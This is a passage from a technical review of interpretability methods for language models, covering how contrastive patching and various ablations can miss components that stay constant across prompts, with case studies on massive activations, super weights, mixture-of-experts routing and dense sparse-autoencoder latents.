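All of these findings rely on closeness, which does not measure causal effect. Suppose one component adds the vector (1, 0) to the stream and another adds (0, 3), for a sum of (1, 3). The first component's importance is 0.25 and the second's is 0.75. If the answer depends only on the first entry, removing the second component does not change the answer, despite its larger score. A head could therefore appear in every route just because it writes a large vector that no later component uses.

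Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, tested whether routes pick out components that affect the output. They used each method to build circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1 percent of a model's connections to all of them, and measured the faithfulness of each circuit. Their summary score is roughly the average distance from perfect faithfulness, so lower is better. On the indirect object task, the results were:

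| Model | Information flow routes | Attribution patching on connections | Random circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.42 | 0.03 | 0.75 |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 0.69 | 0.15 | 0.72 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 0.75 | 0.06 | 0.69 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.83 | 0.01 | 0.74 |

Routes did better than random circuits in GPT-2 small, where Ferrando and Voita found the extra heads, but worse than random in the two largest models. However, the test favours contrastive methods. Connections outside the circuit carry activations from a matched prompt, so a method that includes constant components uses up some of its allowed connections without improving its score. It could do worse than random if it ranked those components first. Mueller and colleagues themselves expect circuits found by swapping activations to do better in a test that swaps activations. When they based attribution patching on averages instead, its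 score in GPT-2 small worsened from 0.03 to 0.29.

They also tested a model they had trained to implement a known circuit for the task, so they could check each connection directly. On a scale where 1 is perfect, routes scored 0.71, attribution patching 0.73 and random circuits 0.44. So closeness does help identify which connections a model uses, at least in a model with a planted circuit. These scores don't show whether the extra heads in GPT-2 small matter.

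Andersen, Rudman and colleagues (2025), in *APP*, compared two ways of scoring attention heads for pruning, which removes parts of a network to make it smaller. An existing method, FLAP, combines the size of a head's weights with statistics of its activations on the task prompts. Their contrastive version multiplies the weights by the difference between activations on the clean and corrupted prompts. They report that some circuits depend on heads that are critical to the task but behave almost identically on both kinds of prompt, and that FLAP keeps these heads while the contrastive version drops them.

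Results on the indirect object task in GPT-2 small are only weak evidence that circuit studies have left shared components out. The contrastive version selected 22 heads, which restored 67 percent of the model's logit difference, and adding the heads that FLAP selected raised this to 93 percent. Some improvement is unsurprising, because the merged set has 54 heads. The test also gives the heads outside the circuit their corrupted activations, so the improvement must come mostly from heads whose activations differ between the prompts.

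In another of their tasks, the model reads "So Emily is such a good friend, isn't" and should continue with "she". Path patching found a circuit of five heads in GPT-2 small. The contrastive version of FLAP kept four of the five, the original version kept three, and the merged set contained all five. The head that the contrastive version dropped had a large enough effect for path patching to find it, so its activation can't have been constant. The difference in its activation was probably small, and a lower cut-off would have kept it.

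Researchers would have to replace the generic heads' activations with values from somewhere other than a matched prompt to find out whether those heads matter. Newer circuit studies mostly keep the paired design. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) builds a corrupted prompt for every clean prompt in all four of its tasks, and for indirect objects it still uses the three-name sentences from 2022. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) evaluates a circuit only together with an explicit rule for what replaces the rest of the model, which can be activations from another prompt, averages or learned constants.

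### Reading what subtraction removes

*Contrastive Projection* (Tuomi, 2026) gives a more direct view of what a comparison cancels. It builds on the logit lens, which applies the model's final conversion to logits at an intermediate layer to show which tokens the residual stream favours there. Tuomi subtracts the stream on one prompt from the stream on another before applying the conversion.

One comparison uses the prompts "The hot dog was" and "The cold dog was" in Phi-2, a model with 2.7 billion parameters. At intermediate layers, the ordinary logit lens shows common words such as "not" and "more" for both prompts. Subtracting the second prompt from the first removes these words and leaves others such as "delicious" and "crispy". Subtracting the first from the second leaves "grooming" and "Paw".

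In another example, the cancelled part includes the model's prediction. Phi-2 predicts "is" after both "The capital of Japan" and "The currency of Japan". The difference between the two streams contains words about places on one side and money on the other. It can help explain how the model distinguishes capitals from currencies, but not why it predicts "is". Tuomi chose the prompts this way because the shared prediction would otherwise hide the information about places and money.

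Tuomi also averages the stream over 100 prose sentences, reads that average, and subtracts it from the stream for a single prompt. The average reads mostly as punctuation and words such as "the" and "a". After the subtraction, the later layers for a sentence about a hot dog read as "delicious" and "cooked".

These readings are sensitive to small changes in the prompt. In the hot and cold dog example, writing the first word of one prompt in lower case moved the best-ranked food word at layer 20 from rank 3 to rank 12. The study also has a single author, who selected the most illustrative cases from several hundred readings. In a check on five networks that differed only in their random starting weights, the top ten words for the same distinction overlapped by 0.08, so the particular words are weak evidence about other models. The appearance of "the" and "not" in the cancelled part also does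 not establish that the components behind them affect the output, because the logit lens shows what the stream contains without testing what the model would do if that content were removed.

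## What does removing an always-active component show?

Removing a component can show that a model depends on it even when exchanging its activation between matched prompts has no effect. To remove, or ablate, a component in a trained network, a researcher has to replace its activation with another value, because later layers need some value in its place. The result therefore depends heavily on where the replacement value comes from.

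### Four replacement values

Zero ablation replaces a component's output with zero. It needs no data, but it treats zero as the component's natural "off" state, and Heimersheim and Nanda point out that zero has no special meaning for an activation. If a component's output is always close to 50, zero is a very unusual input for the layers that use it.

Mean ablation replaces the component's output with its average over some set of inputs, which Heimersheim and Nanda consider slightly more principled than zero ablation. The researcher has to assume that the average is neutral and that the chosen inputs vary in whatever the component responds to. The average may also be a value that never occurs, such as 0 for a component whose output is always +1 or −1.

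Resample ablation replaces the component's activation with its activation on another input, drawn at random, for example from a broad corpus. The new value occurs in normal use, but it carries information about the wrong input. A component that indicates the language of the text might signal French while the rest of the network processes an English sentence.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, propose writing the constant that does the least damage:

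a* = the constant with the lowest average loss over the task's inputs

The loss measures how far the ablated model's output is from the intact model's. There is no formula for the best constant, so Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent.

They argue for this choice by separating two kinds of damage: deletion, which removes information about the input, and spoofing, which adds misleading information. Spoofing makes the model treat the input as a different one or puts the model in a state that never occurred in training. In all four methods the replacement is independent of the input, so they all delete all the information the component carried about it. Any extra damage from one method must therefore come from spoofing. No random replacement can have a lower expected loss than the best constant, because its expected loss is an average of the losses from different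 constants.

For the median component of GPT-2 small on the indirect object task, the loss under optimal ablation was 11.1 percent of the loss under zero ablation, 17.7 percent of the loss under resampling, and 33.0 percent of the loss under mean ablation. By this account, most of the damage in ordinary ablation experiments comes from misleading signals.

The gate g in the small network, y = g·s + b, shows how the choice affects a constant component. Suppose g is 2 on a quarter of the inputs in a broad corpus and 0 on the rest, so its mean is 0.5.

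| Replacement for g | Value written | y on the clean prompt | Loss in y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Mean over the two compared prompts | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| Mean over the corpus | 0.5 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| Resampling from the corpus | 2 a quarter of the time, otherwise 0 | 5 or 3 | 1.5 on average |
| Optimal constant for the two compared prompts | 2 | 5 | 0 |

Optimal ablation misses g if the researcher fits the constant to the compared prompts, because the best constant is then the value g already has. Li and Janson also report that, of the ablations they compared, optimal ablation ranks components most like a matched-prompt swap does, with a rank correlation of 0.907, against 0.590 for zero ablation. They count this in its favour, but a matched-prompt swap misses components that are constant across the prompts, so optimal ablation may miss them too.

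To detect g, a researcher has to take the replacement value from inputs on which g varies, and even a broad corpus may not contain any. If b is 3 throughout the corpus as well as on the two prompts, its corpus mean, a random sample and the optimal constant are all 3, so only zero ablation changes the output.

### Activations that stay near 2,500

Large language models contain activations that behave much like b. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines a massive activation as one with a magnitude above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median. For a short sentence in LLaMA2-7B, the residual stream at a middle layer holds roughly 40,000 numbers, of which at most four are massive. They are always in the same two channels (entries of the stream's vector), and they occur at the first token and at the first full stop or line break.

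In LLaMA2-7B, the largest of these activations averaged 2,556.8 over 100 long sequences, with a standard deviation of 141.0, about 5.5 percent of the mean. In LLaMA2-13B, the largest averaged −1,277.5, with a standard deviation of 14.6, about 1 percent. An activation of median size in LLaMA2-7B averaged 0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.3.

Sun and colleagues then overwrote the massive activations at the layer where they first appear and measured the model's perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well. A perplexity of 5 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between five equally likely tokens. Setting the activations to zero raised LLaMA2-13B's perplexity on Wikipedia text from 4.88 to 5,729. When they were set to their averages over a broad corpus instead, perplexity stayed at 4.88.

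Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, repeated the experiment on more than a dozen models. Some of their perplexities on Wikipedia text were:

| Model | Intact | Set to mean | Set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 4.99 | 4.99 | about 26 million |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 9.07 | 9.07 | 6,249 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 10.89 | 109.65 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 6.38 | 7.09 |
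| Falcon-2-11B | 4.91 | 4.91 | 5.28 |
| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.08 | 6.23 |

The averages were harmless in all of these models, but the effect of zeros ranged from slight to catastrophic. Owen and colleagues found no clear way to tell in advance which models zeros would break.

Mean ablation over a broad corpus can make a component look unimportant when the model can't work without it, but this depends on how the researcher takes the average. Both studies averaged only over the places where massive activations occur, and Owen and colleagues kept separate averages for first tokens and later ones. If they had averaged the whole channel over all 4,096 tokens of a sequence, a single value of 2,557 would have added only about 0.6 to the average, so replacing the first token's value with that average would have been nearly the same as setting it to zero.

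Massive activations seem to work by attracting attention. Most heads in the later layers attend mainly to the tokens that have them and copy almost the same vector from those tokens to every later position, which amounts to adding a constant. When Sun and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 with an explicit constant built into its attention layers, the model didn't develop massive activations.

In *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) used sequences of five random tokens to look for what triggers massive activations. In one example from LLaMA-3.2-1B, channel 894 of the input to an early MLP was 8.8 at the first token and between −0.8 and 1.1 at the others. Only the first token developed massive activations. Mao and colleagues then fed that MLP random vectors. It produced massive activations when a vector's largest number was in channel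 894, but not when the largest number was in either of two other channels they show. Meaningless text was enough to trigger massive activations, which fits the idea that they don't depend on what a prompt is about.

### A few weights and one channel

In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) traced activations of this kind to individual weights, the fixed numbers a model learns in training. They ran a single prompt and looked for an early MLP whose final matrix has a spike in both its input and its output. The positions of the two spikes identify the weight that connects them, which in Llama-7B is a single weight among billions.

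Setting Llama-7B's super weight to zero raised the model's perplexity on Wikipedia text from 5.67 to 1,211 and lowered its average accuracy on seven question-answering and word-prediction tasks from 70.1 to 35.1 percent. When Yu and colleagues instead removed the 7,000 largest other weights, some of them larger than the super weight, accuracy fell only to 69.2 percent.

They also removed the super weight while restoring the massive activation it produces, and report that this recovered about 42 percent of the lost accuracy. The weight must therefore matter in other ways, perhaps through its smaller effects on other tokens. The 42 percent figure is doubtful, because two of the seven scores after the restoration match the original ones to two decimal places, which may be a copying error, while the others are still far below.

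Yu and colleagues write that the activation has exactly the same magnitude whatever the prompt, but their plot for Llama-7B tracks it across layers, not prompts. Sun and colleagues give better evidence on prompts. The channels in which they found massive activations include 2533 and 4743, which the super weights in Llama 2 7B and 13B write to. Those massive activations vary with a standard deviation of about 1 to 6 percent, so the activation is close to constant, but "exactly" is probably too strong.

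Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, replicated the removal in five models at the positions the earlier study had identified. Zeroing two weights in OLMo-1B raised its perplexity from 13.09 to 47,951. They also ran 1,000 text samples through the intact model and recorded which weights produced the largest spikes. Nine positions appeared in every sample. This shows that the spikes recur at the same positions, but not whether their values stay the same.

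In five other models, Subramanian and colleagues picked the weights by size alone, and zeroing them had almost no effect. They take this as a sign that the phenomenon isn't universal, but the selection method changed along with the models. One of the five was LLaMA-3.2-1B, whose perplexity rose from 9 to over 6,000 when Owen and colleagues zeroed its massive activations. That model clearly depends on a near-constant component, and picking the largest weights didn't find it.

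LLaDA-8B, a diffusion language model, provides a more extreme case. It starts from masked text and fills in the tokens over many steps instead of writing from left to right. Conzelmann, Catalan-Tatjer and Liu (2026), in *Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models*, found a channel whose activation stays very high at every token position through the first half of the layers, up to five times as high as the next largest. They liken it to a constant bias. Removing it reduced accuracy on a small subset of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 83 percent to 0. When asked about the price of 16 glasses, the model only repeated the word "buy".

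Removing the highest channel of Llama-3.1-8B, an ordinary left-to-right model with nearly the same architecture, lowered its score by only 4 percentage points. Conzelmann and colleagues conclude that ordinary models of this size have no comparable weak spot. That is hard to accept because when Subramanian and colleagues zeroed three super weights in the closely related Llama-3-8B, its perplexity became infinite. The highest channel in Llama-3.1-8B changes at almost every layer, so the channel Conzelmann and colleagues removed may not carry massive activations.

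### Would patching have missed them?

None of these studies ran a contrastive attribution method on the components they removed, so we can only infer that such a method would miss them. The inference is stronger for some components than for others.

We can nearly prove that patching between two prompts with the same first token would miss a massive activation at that token in a left-to-right model. Attention only carries information forwards, so everything the model computes at the first token depends on that token alone. "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in" both begin with "The", so every activation at that position is the same in both runs. Many models also place a fixed marker before every prompt, so all their prompts have the same first token. In LLaMA2-13B, massive activations occur only at the first token, so patching between two prompts that share that token would give these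 activations a score of zero.

At a later token, or when the first tokens differ, a patch would change the activation by a few percent. In the experiments with averages, replacing each value with a slightly different one left perplexity almost unchanged, which suggests that the patch would hardly matter. But perplexity measures general text prediction, and a sensitive measure on a particular task might still detect a small effect.

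The case for LLaDA is weaker. The model reads in both directions, so later tokens can affect the first one. Conzelmann and colleagues show that the channel stays high across positions and barely changes between denoising steps, so it is shared but not necessarily constant.

### Is the damage an artefact?

Zero is far outside the normal range of an activation that is usually 2,500. The later layers never received such a value in training, so the collapse may show only that they can't process it. In Li and Janson's terms, nearly all of the damage is spoofing, because replacing the activation with the right constant instead of zero causes almost none.

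That description is fair if importance means information about the input. But the question about b was whether the output depends on its value, and a model that fails without a particular constant does depend on it. The size of the disturbance alone doesn't explain the failure either, because Falcon-2-11B and Phi-4 also have massive activations and lose little when those are set to zero.

As a control, Sun and colleagues zeroed an equal number of median-sized activations and saw no damage, but changing 0.2 to 0 is a tiny change compared with changing 2,500 to 0. Yu and colleagues removed 7,000 large weights, which is a more convincing control. They also multiplied the super weight by factors of up to 3 and found that some increase slightly improved accuracy, so the model tolerates at least some departures from the trained value.

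Zeroing can't show that a model needs this particular mechanism. Sun and colleagues trained a GPT-2 with an explicit constant, and it worked without massive activations. The trained LLaMA2 models depend on theirs because they learned to use them.

Other components can also compensate for an ablation, which makes the removed component look less important than it is. Heimersheim and Nanda describe this in the indirect object task, where ablating a name mover head causes a backup head to start copying the name. They cite a study of this "Hydra effect" in which the backup made up for about 70% of the lost contribution. At that rate, ablating a head that adds 10 to the logit of the right answer would lower the logit by only 3.

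Compensation can't explain the collapses, since it would have made them milder. It matters much more when an ablation has little effect. If ablating each of the generic heads that Ferrando and Voita found in GPT-2 small one at a time changed little, the heads might be unimportant, or several might be able to supply the same constant. Ablating them together would help distinguish these possibilities.

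### Needed for the task, or for everything?

A behaviour can depend on a component that isn't specific to it. Yu and colleagues gave Llama-7B the prompt "Summer is hot. Winter is", which it completes with "cold" at a probability of 81.4 percent. Without the super weight, its top prediction was "the", at 9.0 percent. Across 500 other prompts, removing the weight roughly doubled the average probability of "the", and raised the probability of the full stop about fivefold and the comma about tenfold. The weight therefore seems to suppress common words and punctuation in general, though a researcher who tested only the prompt about winter might conclude that it belongs to a mechanism for opposites.

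The remedy is to measure damage on unrelated tasks as well. The scores that Yu and colleagues report for Llama-7B allow this:

| Task | Intact | Without the super weight | Accuracy from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last word of a passage (LAMBADA) | 73.5% | 0.5% | near 0% |
| Science exam questions (SciQ) | 94.6% | 39.4% | 25% |
| Everyday physical reasoning (PIQA) | 78.7% | 59.9% | 50% |
| What a pronoun refers to (Winogrande) | 70.0% | 56.1% | 50% |

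Removing the weight eliminated about two thirds or more of the model's advantage over guessing on every task, so there is no sign that the weight serves one task in particular. The raw losses range from 14 to 73 points, with the largest in predicting last words, but much of that spread comes from the format of the tasks, because a broken model still gets half of the two-choice questions right by luck.

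Even after correcting for guessing, some measures are more sensitive to damage than others. When Subramanian and colleagues zeroed two weights in OLMo-7B, its perplexity rose by a factor of about 4,400, but its accuracy on four-choice science questions fell only from 73.3 to 60.5 percent. They suggest that a model can still pick the likeliest of four fixed answers when it can no longer write sensible text. If the task under study is scored with one measure and the control tasks with another, a component that all the tasks depend on could look specialized.

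Reporting the two losses side by side is also better than subtracting one from the other. If removing b causes a loss of 3 units on the task and on every control task, the difference is zero, and b is again missing from the results.

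## Can activation statistics find shared components?

Activation statistics can find components that are active in every condition if researchers rank components by how consistently they are active, instead of by how much their activity differs between conditions. One such statistic is how often an attention head appears in information flow routes. The ranking helps researchers decide which components to ablate first, but it mixes components whose content stays constant with ones whose content changes, and it doesn't show which ones the model depends on.

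### Experts that every subject uses

Mixture-of-experts models select some of their components separately for each token, which makes it easy to measure how consistently each one is used. Each layer has many sub-networks called experts instead of a single MLP. A router gives every expert a weight, and only the k experts with the largest weights process the token. The layer multiplies their outputs by the weights and adds the results to the residual stream.

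One might expect the router to send mathematics to some experts and law to others. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, tested this with a procedure they call CommitteeAudit. They sorted the 57 subjects of MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions, into nine domains, and did the following for each layer:

1. Run every question and record the router's weights for all the experts at the last token.
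2. Average each expert's weight within each domain, and continue only with domains whose routing forms a distinct enough cluster.
3. Rank the experts within each domain by average weight. An expert outside the top k gets rank k + 1.
4. Keep the experts that are in the top k in more than 80 percent of the domains. With nine domains, that means at least eight.
5. Compute the mean and variance of each remaining expert's rank across domains. Drop an expert if another one beats it on one of these measures and is at least as good on the other.

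The experts that remain are the layer's "standing committee". Step 4 does the opposite of the language-neuron method, which discards neurons that fire equally often in every language.

| Model | Experts per layer | Used per token (k) | Overlap between domains | Committee size | Committee's share of routing weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 64 | 8 | 0.874 | 1–3 | 14.5–44.0% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 64 | 6 | 0.867 | 1–4 | 20.4–70.5% |
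| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 128 | 8 | 0.867 | 1–5 | 14.2–67.0% |

The overlap is the number of experts in the top k of both domains, divided by the number in the top k of either. If two domains share seven of their top eight experts, the overlap is 7/9, or 0.78. An average of 0.87 therefore means domains typically share seven or eight. Two random sets of eight from 64 would share about one.

In Wang, Xu and colleagues' layer-by-layer results, the committee receives more than half of the routing weight in 10 of 26 layers in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, 5 of 48 in Qwen3-30B-A3B, and none of the 16 in OLMoE. These results don't support their claim that the committee consistently captures the majority of the routing weight.

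Part of the shortfall comes from step 5, which can drop experts that rank near the top in every domain. In OLMoE's first layer, expert 49 ranks first in all nine domains, so its mean rank is 1 and its variance is 0. No other expert can match both values, so the committee has only one member, however many others are in the top eight in every domain. In layer 3 of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the same six experts are the top six in all nine domains, but only four are in the committee. Someone looking for shared components would do better to stop after step 4.

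DeepSeek-V2-Lite also has two experts per layer that process every token without going through the router. Its designers added these shared experts to hold common knowledge so that the routed experts could specialize. The audit scores only routed experts, so it omits the shared ones, although they are the clearest case of a shared component in any of the three models. Their output still varies with the token.

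### The last token and the choice of text

Step 1 may account for much of the high overlap. Multiple-choice prompts on different subjects often end with the same few tokens, such as "Answer:". *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (Aleksandrov, Bashirov et al., 2026) cites earlier evidence that routing depends mostly on the token being processed and less on its context. If a mathematics prompt and a law prompt both end in a colon, the router may send the colon to the same experts in both prompts but send the words of the two questions to different experts.

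Wang, Xu and colleagues ran a second audit on DeepSeek-V2-Lite, using 1,000 web texts in ten languages, sorted into four language groups. The committees again had one to four members, which received between 12.4 and 66.3 percent of the routing weight. The researchers conclude that standing committees don't depend on the multiple-choice format.

But the two audits mostly pick different experts. In the 14 layers reported for both, the exam questions give 32 committee members and the web texts give 28, and only 8 are the same. About one match would be expected by chance, so a few experts do seem to be shared across both kinds of text. Most of the others are consistent across the nine domains of one exam but not across the two datasets. (Step 5 may also exaggerate the difference, because it drops some experts that the router uses everywhere.)

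Membership also depends on k. When Wang, Xu and colleagues repeated the audit of OLMoE with other values of k, 39 percent of the original members remained at k = 6, 17 percent at k = 4, and fewer than 30 percent at k = 12 or k = 16.

### Masking the committee

To test whether the committee matters, Wang, Xu and colleagues masked it in one layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite at a time. They suppressed its routing weights, rescaled the remaining ones, and ran the exam questions again. They did this for 11 layers, including these five:

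| Layer masked | Experts masked | Their share of routing weight | Correct | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | – | 39% | 3% |
| 3 | 4 | 66.3% | 17% | 33% |
| 10 | 1 | 23.6% | 9% | 36% |
| 19 | 4 | 70.5% | 7% | 37% |
| 21 | 1 | 22.1% | 5% | 37% |
| 26 | 2 | 34.6% | 3% | 38% |

Masking experts does large damage everywhere, but the damage increases with layer depth rather than routing weight. Masking one expert with 22 percent of the routing weight in layer 21 did more harm than masking four with a combined 66 percent in layer 3. If routing weight measured importance, masking the four experts should have done more harm.

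The scores are also suspiciously low. With layer 26 masked, the model still answered 62 percent of the questions. Guessing randomly among four options on those would have gotten about 15 percent of all the questions right, but the model got only 3 percent right. Lost knowledge alone can't explain a result so far below chance. Perhaps the masked model wrote malformed answers that the scoring counted as wrong.

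Wang, Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare the committee with randomly chosen experts, or with other experts that the router uses equally often. Without these comparisons, the test shows that removing the committee's experts is harmful, but not that it is more harmful than removing others.

The rescaling may also account for part of the drop. Ali, Bibi and colleagues (2026), in *What We Keep of What We Forget*, compared ways of handling removed experts and found that the results depend on whether the model was trained with rescaled weights. DeepSeek-V2-Lite was not, and after they removed half the experts in every layer, its accuracy across nine tasks was 4.67 points lower when the remaining weights were rescaled than when they were left alone. Rescaling in a single layer probably does less harm, so it is unlikely to explain a drop of 20 to 36 points. Masking other experts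 with the same rescaling would measure its effect directly.

### Experts that the router rarely uses

A component can be active in every prompt and still be active on very few tokens. Su, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, found experts of this kind by looking at the size of their outputs instead of how often the router chose them. They recorded the largest number that each expert's final matrix produced. An expert counts as a super expert if:

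- its largest output is in the top 0.5 percent for the model;
- that output is more than a tenth of the largest in the model;
- the expert is in one of the layers where massive activations form.

Qwen3-30B-A3B has three super experts among its 6,144 experts, one in each of layers 1, 2 and 3. Their largest outputs are 744, 540 and 430, while the largest from any other expert is 63.5. They produce the massive activations described earlier, which disappeared when Su and colleagues removed all three. Removing them also lowered the model's average score on nine tasks from 70.2 to 55.0, and its score on school mathematics from 89.6 to 42.4. Removing randomly chosen experts instead gave an average of 70.4.

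Su and colleagues also looked for super experts with other kinds of text, including mathematics problems and code, and found that the set did not depend on the data. This makes super experts good examples of important shared components, and CommitteeAudit misses them in Qwen3-30B-A3B. None of the three appears in the committees of the first four layers. (DeepSeek-V2-Lite is less clear. Expert 38 is a super expert in layer 4 and the only committee member in layer 5, and the two papers may number the layers differently.)

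The audit probably misses super experts because it records only the last token. Super experts respond strongly to the few tokens that attract most of the attention, which are usually at the start of the text. Counting over all tokens wouldn't make them stand out either. Aleksandrov and colleagues found that super experts in a closely related Qwen model receive between 0.1 and 1.3 times as many tokens as they would if the router spread tokens evenly.

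Aleksandrov and colleagues then tested the effect of relying on such counts. They adapted the Qwen model to label toxic comments by adding 200 learned vectors to its input, and masked the half of the experts in each layer that the router used least, about 3,000 in total. The masked experts included all three super experts, and every answer became unreadable. When the researchers used a mask of the same size that spared these three, the answers were readable again and scored 0.803 out of 1, compared with 0.816 for the intact model.

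Output size isn't a reliable measure of importance either. In gpt-oss-20b, Aleksandrov and colleagues identified two super experts, each of which receives about three times as many tokens as it would under an even split. Removing both raised the unadapted model's score slightly, from 0.631 to 0.660. Each attention head in that model has a built-in way to attend to no token, so the model may not need massive activations to attract surplus attention.

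### Latents that are active on much of the text

Most models have no router to audit, but researchers can run a similar search on the latents of a sparse autoencoder. Only a few latents should be active on any one token, so a latent that is active on a large share of tokens can look like a training failure. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested whether it is one in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*. They call a latent dense if it is active on more than 10 percent of tokens.

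They took an autoencoder trained on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, found the directions in the residual stream that its dense latents represent, and set the model's activations to zero along those directions. A new autoencoder trained on the altered activations learned hardly any dense latents. As a control, they did the same with an equal number of latents that weren't dense, and the new autoencoder still learned many dense ones. The outcome was the same for autoencoders with 16,384 and 32,768 latents.

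The density therefore comes from the model's activations, but a dense latent may not correspond to a single thing the model computes. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues suspect that some dense latents are noisy mixtures of rarer signals. Removing their directions would presumably make these mixtures disappear too, so the retraining test can't rule them out.

The researchers sorted dense latents into six kinds:

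| Kind | What the latents follow or do |
|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of the sentence, paragraph or text |
| Context-binding | The current topic of a passage, which differs from text to text |
| Nullspace | Directions with little direct effect on the logits |
| Alphabet | Raise or lower the logits of tokens that begin with a particular letter |
| Meaningful-word | Whether the token is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb |
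| PCA | The direction along which activations vary most |

These categories cover less than half of the dense latents they studied.

### A dense direction that changes the model's confidence

One pair of nullspace latents gives the best evidence that a dense latent can affect the output. Nullspace latents align with directions in the residual stream that have almost no direct effect on the logits. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues looked for latents aligned with the ten weakest of these directions. Only 0.4 percent of the latents at layer 25 met their cut-off for alignment, but three quarters of those were dense, and they made up 40 percent of the layer's dense latents.

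Such a direction can still affect the logits through the rescaling step just before them. That step divides the stream by a measure of its overall size, so a large value in an otherwise unused direction shrinks everything else. Suppose a model is choosing between two tokens with logits of 6 and 2, which give the leading token a probability of 98 percent. If a large value in the unused direction doubles the size of the stream, the logits become 3 and 1. The ranking stays the same, but the leading token's probability falls to 88 percent.

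To test for this, the researchers ablated each latent's direction by replacing the stream's value along it with a constant, then measured the entropy of the prediction. Entropy is higher when the model spreads its probability over more tokens. Ablating the direction of one pair lowered entropy far more than ablating a typical latent from a random sample of 50. The effect was much smaller when they froze the rescaling factor, so the pair seems to make the model less confident largely through the rescaling step. Ablating some of the other nullspace latents had almost no effect.

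This direction works like the gate g in the small network, except that it scales every logit. Patching between two prompts where its value is the same would therefore miss it. In ordinary text its value varies and correlates strongly with the entropy of the prediction.

### Frequent is not constant

Context-binding latents are the clearest example of how a component can be active in every text but do different things in each. They come in pairs that point in opposite directions, and the active member often changes when the topic does. A pair in layer 12 seemed to separate facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another.

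Sun, Stolfo and colleagues tested this by pushing the stream towards one latent or the other while the model continued a text. A second language model classified each continuation by which latent's examples it resembled. For that pair, it labelled 4.3 percent of cases unclear when the examples came from the same text and 71.1 percent when they came from other texts. The pair appears to have a general job with different content each time, like a name mover head, but the researchers can't rule out that it follows some abstract property that is hard to put into words.

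Whether a component is constant also depends on the comparison. A latent that tracks only position changes from token to token within a text. But it will have the same values in two prompts that differ in one word and have the same length and punctuation, so patching between them will miss it.

A latent can also pass the 10 percent threshold without being active in every condition. Suppose a collection of text contains equal amounts of ten languages. A latent that is active on every token in two languages and no others is active on 20 percent of all tokens, so it counts as dense. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) searches for latents that are both dense and specific to one language. To find shared latents, a researcher has to count activity separately in each condition, as CommitteeAudit does for domains.

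Raising the threshold narrows the list but doesn't solve the problem. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) describes a group of latents active on more than 90 percent of tokens. But a latent's activation can't be negative, so an autoencoder needs two latents to represent a direction that can take either sign. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues found that most latents active on more than 30 percent of tokens have a nearly opposite partner. If a direction is positive on half the tokens and negative on the rest, the model uses it on every token, but each latent is active on only 50 percent and falls below a 90 percent threshold.

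A constant component may not have a latent. An autoencoder reconstructs an activation as a weighted sum of its latents' vectors plus a fixed vector, called the bias. If a component such as b adds the same vector to the stream on every token, the bias can represent it without any active latents. Training favors this use of the bias because it rewards the autoencoder for keeping latents inactive. A search of only the latents could therefore find many shared components but miss the constant ones.

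The direct test for a constant component is to measure how much its activation varies across inputs, as with the massive activations in LLaMA2. CommitteeAudit's variance doesn't measure this because it compares ranks based on domain averages. An expert with a weight of 0.2 on every question has the same average as one with a weight of 0.4 on half the questions and 0 on the rest.

Some researchers already use activation statistics to identify consistently active components and discard them. In *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search*, Herring, Naviasky and Malhotra (2026) flag neurons that are among the most active 0.1 percent on at least 80 percent of varied prompts and exclude them from their results. Someone looking for shared components could start by ablating the neurons on such a list.

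## Can a different comparison bring a shared component into view?

A new comparison can reveal a shared component if the component has a different value in one of the new conditions. The gate g in the small network is 2 on both the Colosseum and the Louvre prompt, but it might be 0 on a prompt that doesn't ask for a location. A researcher can add such a prompt, or compare the model with one that lacks the component.

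### Four prompts instead of two

Suppose two prompts mention the Colosseum and two mention the Louvre. In each pair, one prompt ends where a city should follow, as in "The Colosseum is in the city of", and the other ends where something other than a location should follow, as in "The Colosseum is made of". Statisticians call this layout a two-by-two factorial design, and brain imaging studies use it too.

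The output is still y = g·s + b, the logit for "Rome". The signal s is 1 for the Colosseum and 0 for the Louvre. The gate g is 2 when the prompt asks for a city and 0 when it doesn't, and b is always 3.

| | Colosseum, city | Louvre, city | Colosseum, no city | Louvre, no city | Effect of landmark | Effect of task | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
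| g | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| b | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Output y | 5 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The effect of the landmark is the average difference between Colosseum and Louvre prompts, and the effect of the task is the average difference between prompts that ask for a city and prompts that don't. The interaction is how much the landmark's effect changes when the prompt asks for a city. For the output, these are:

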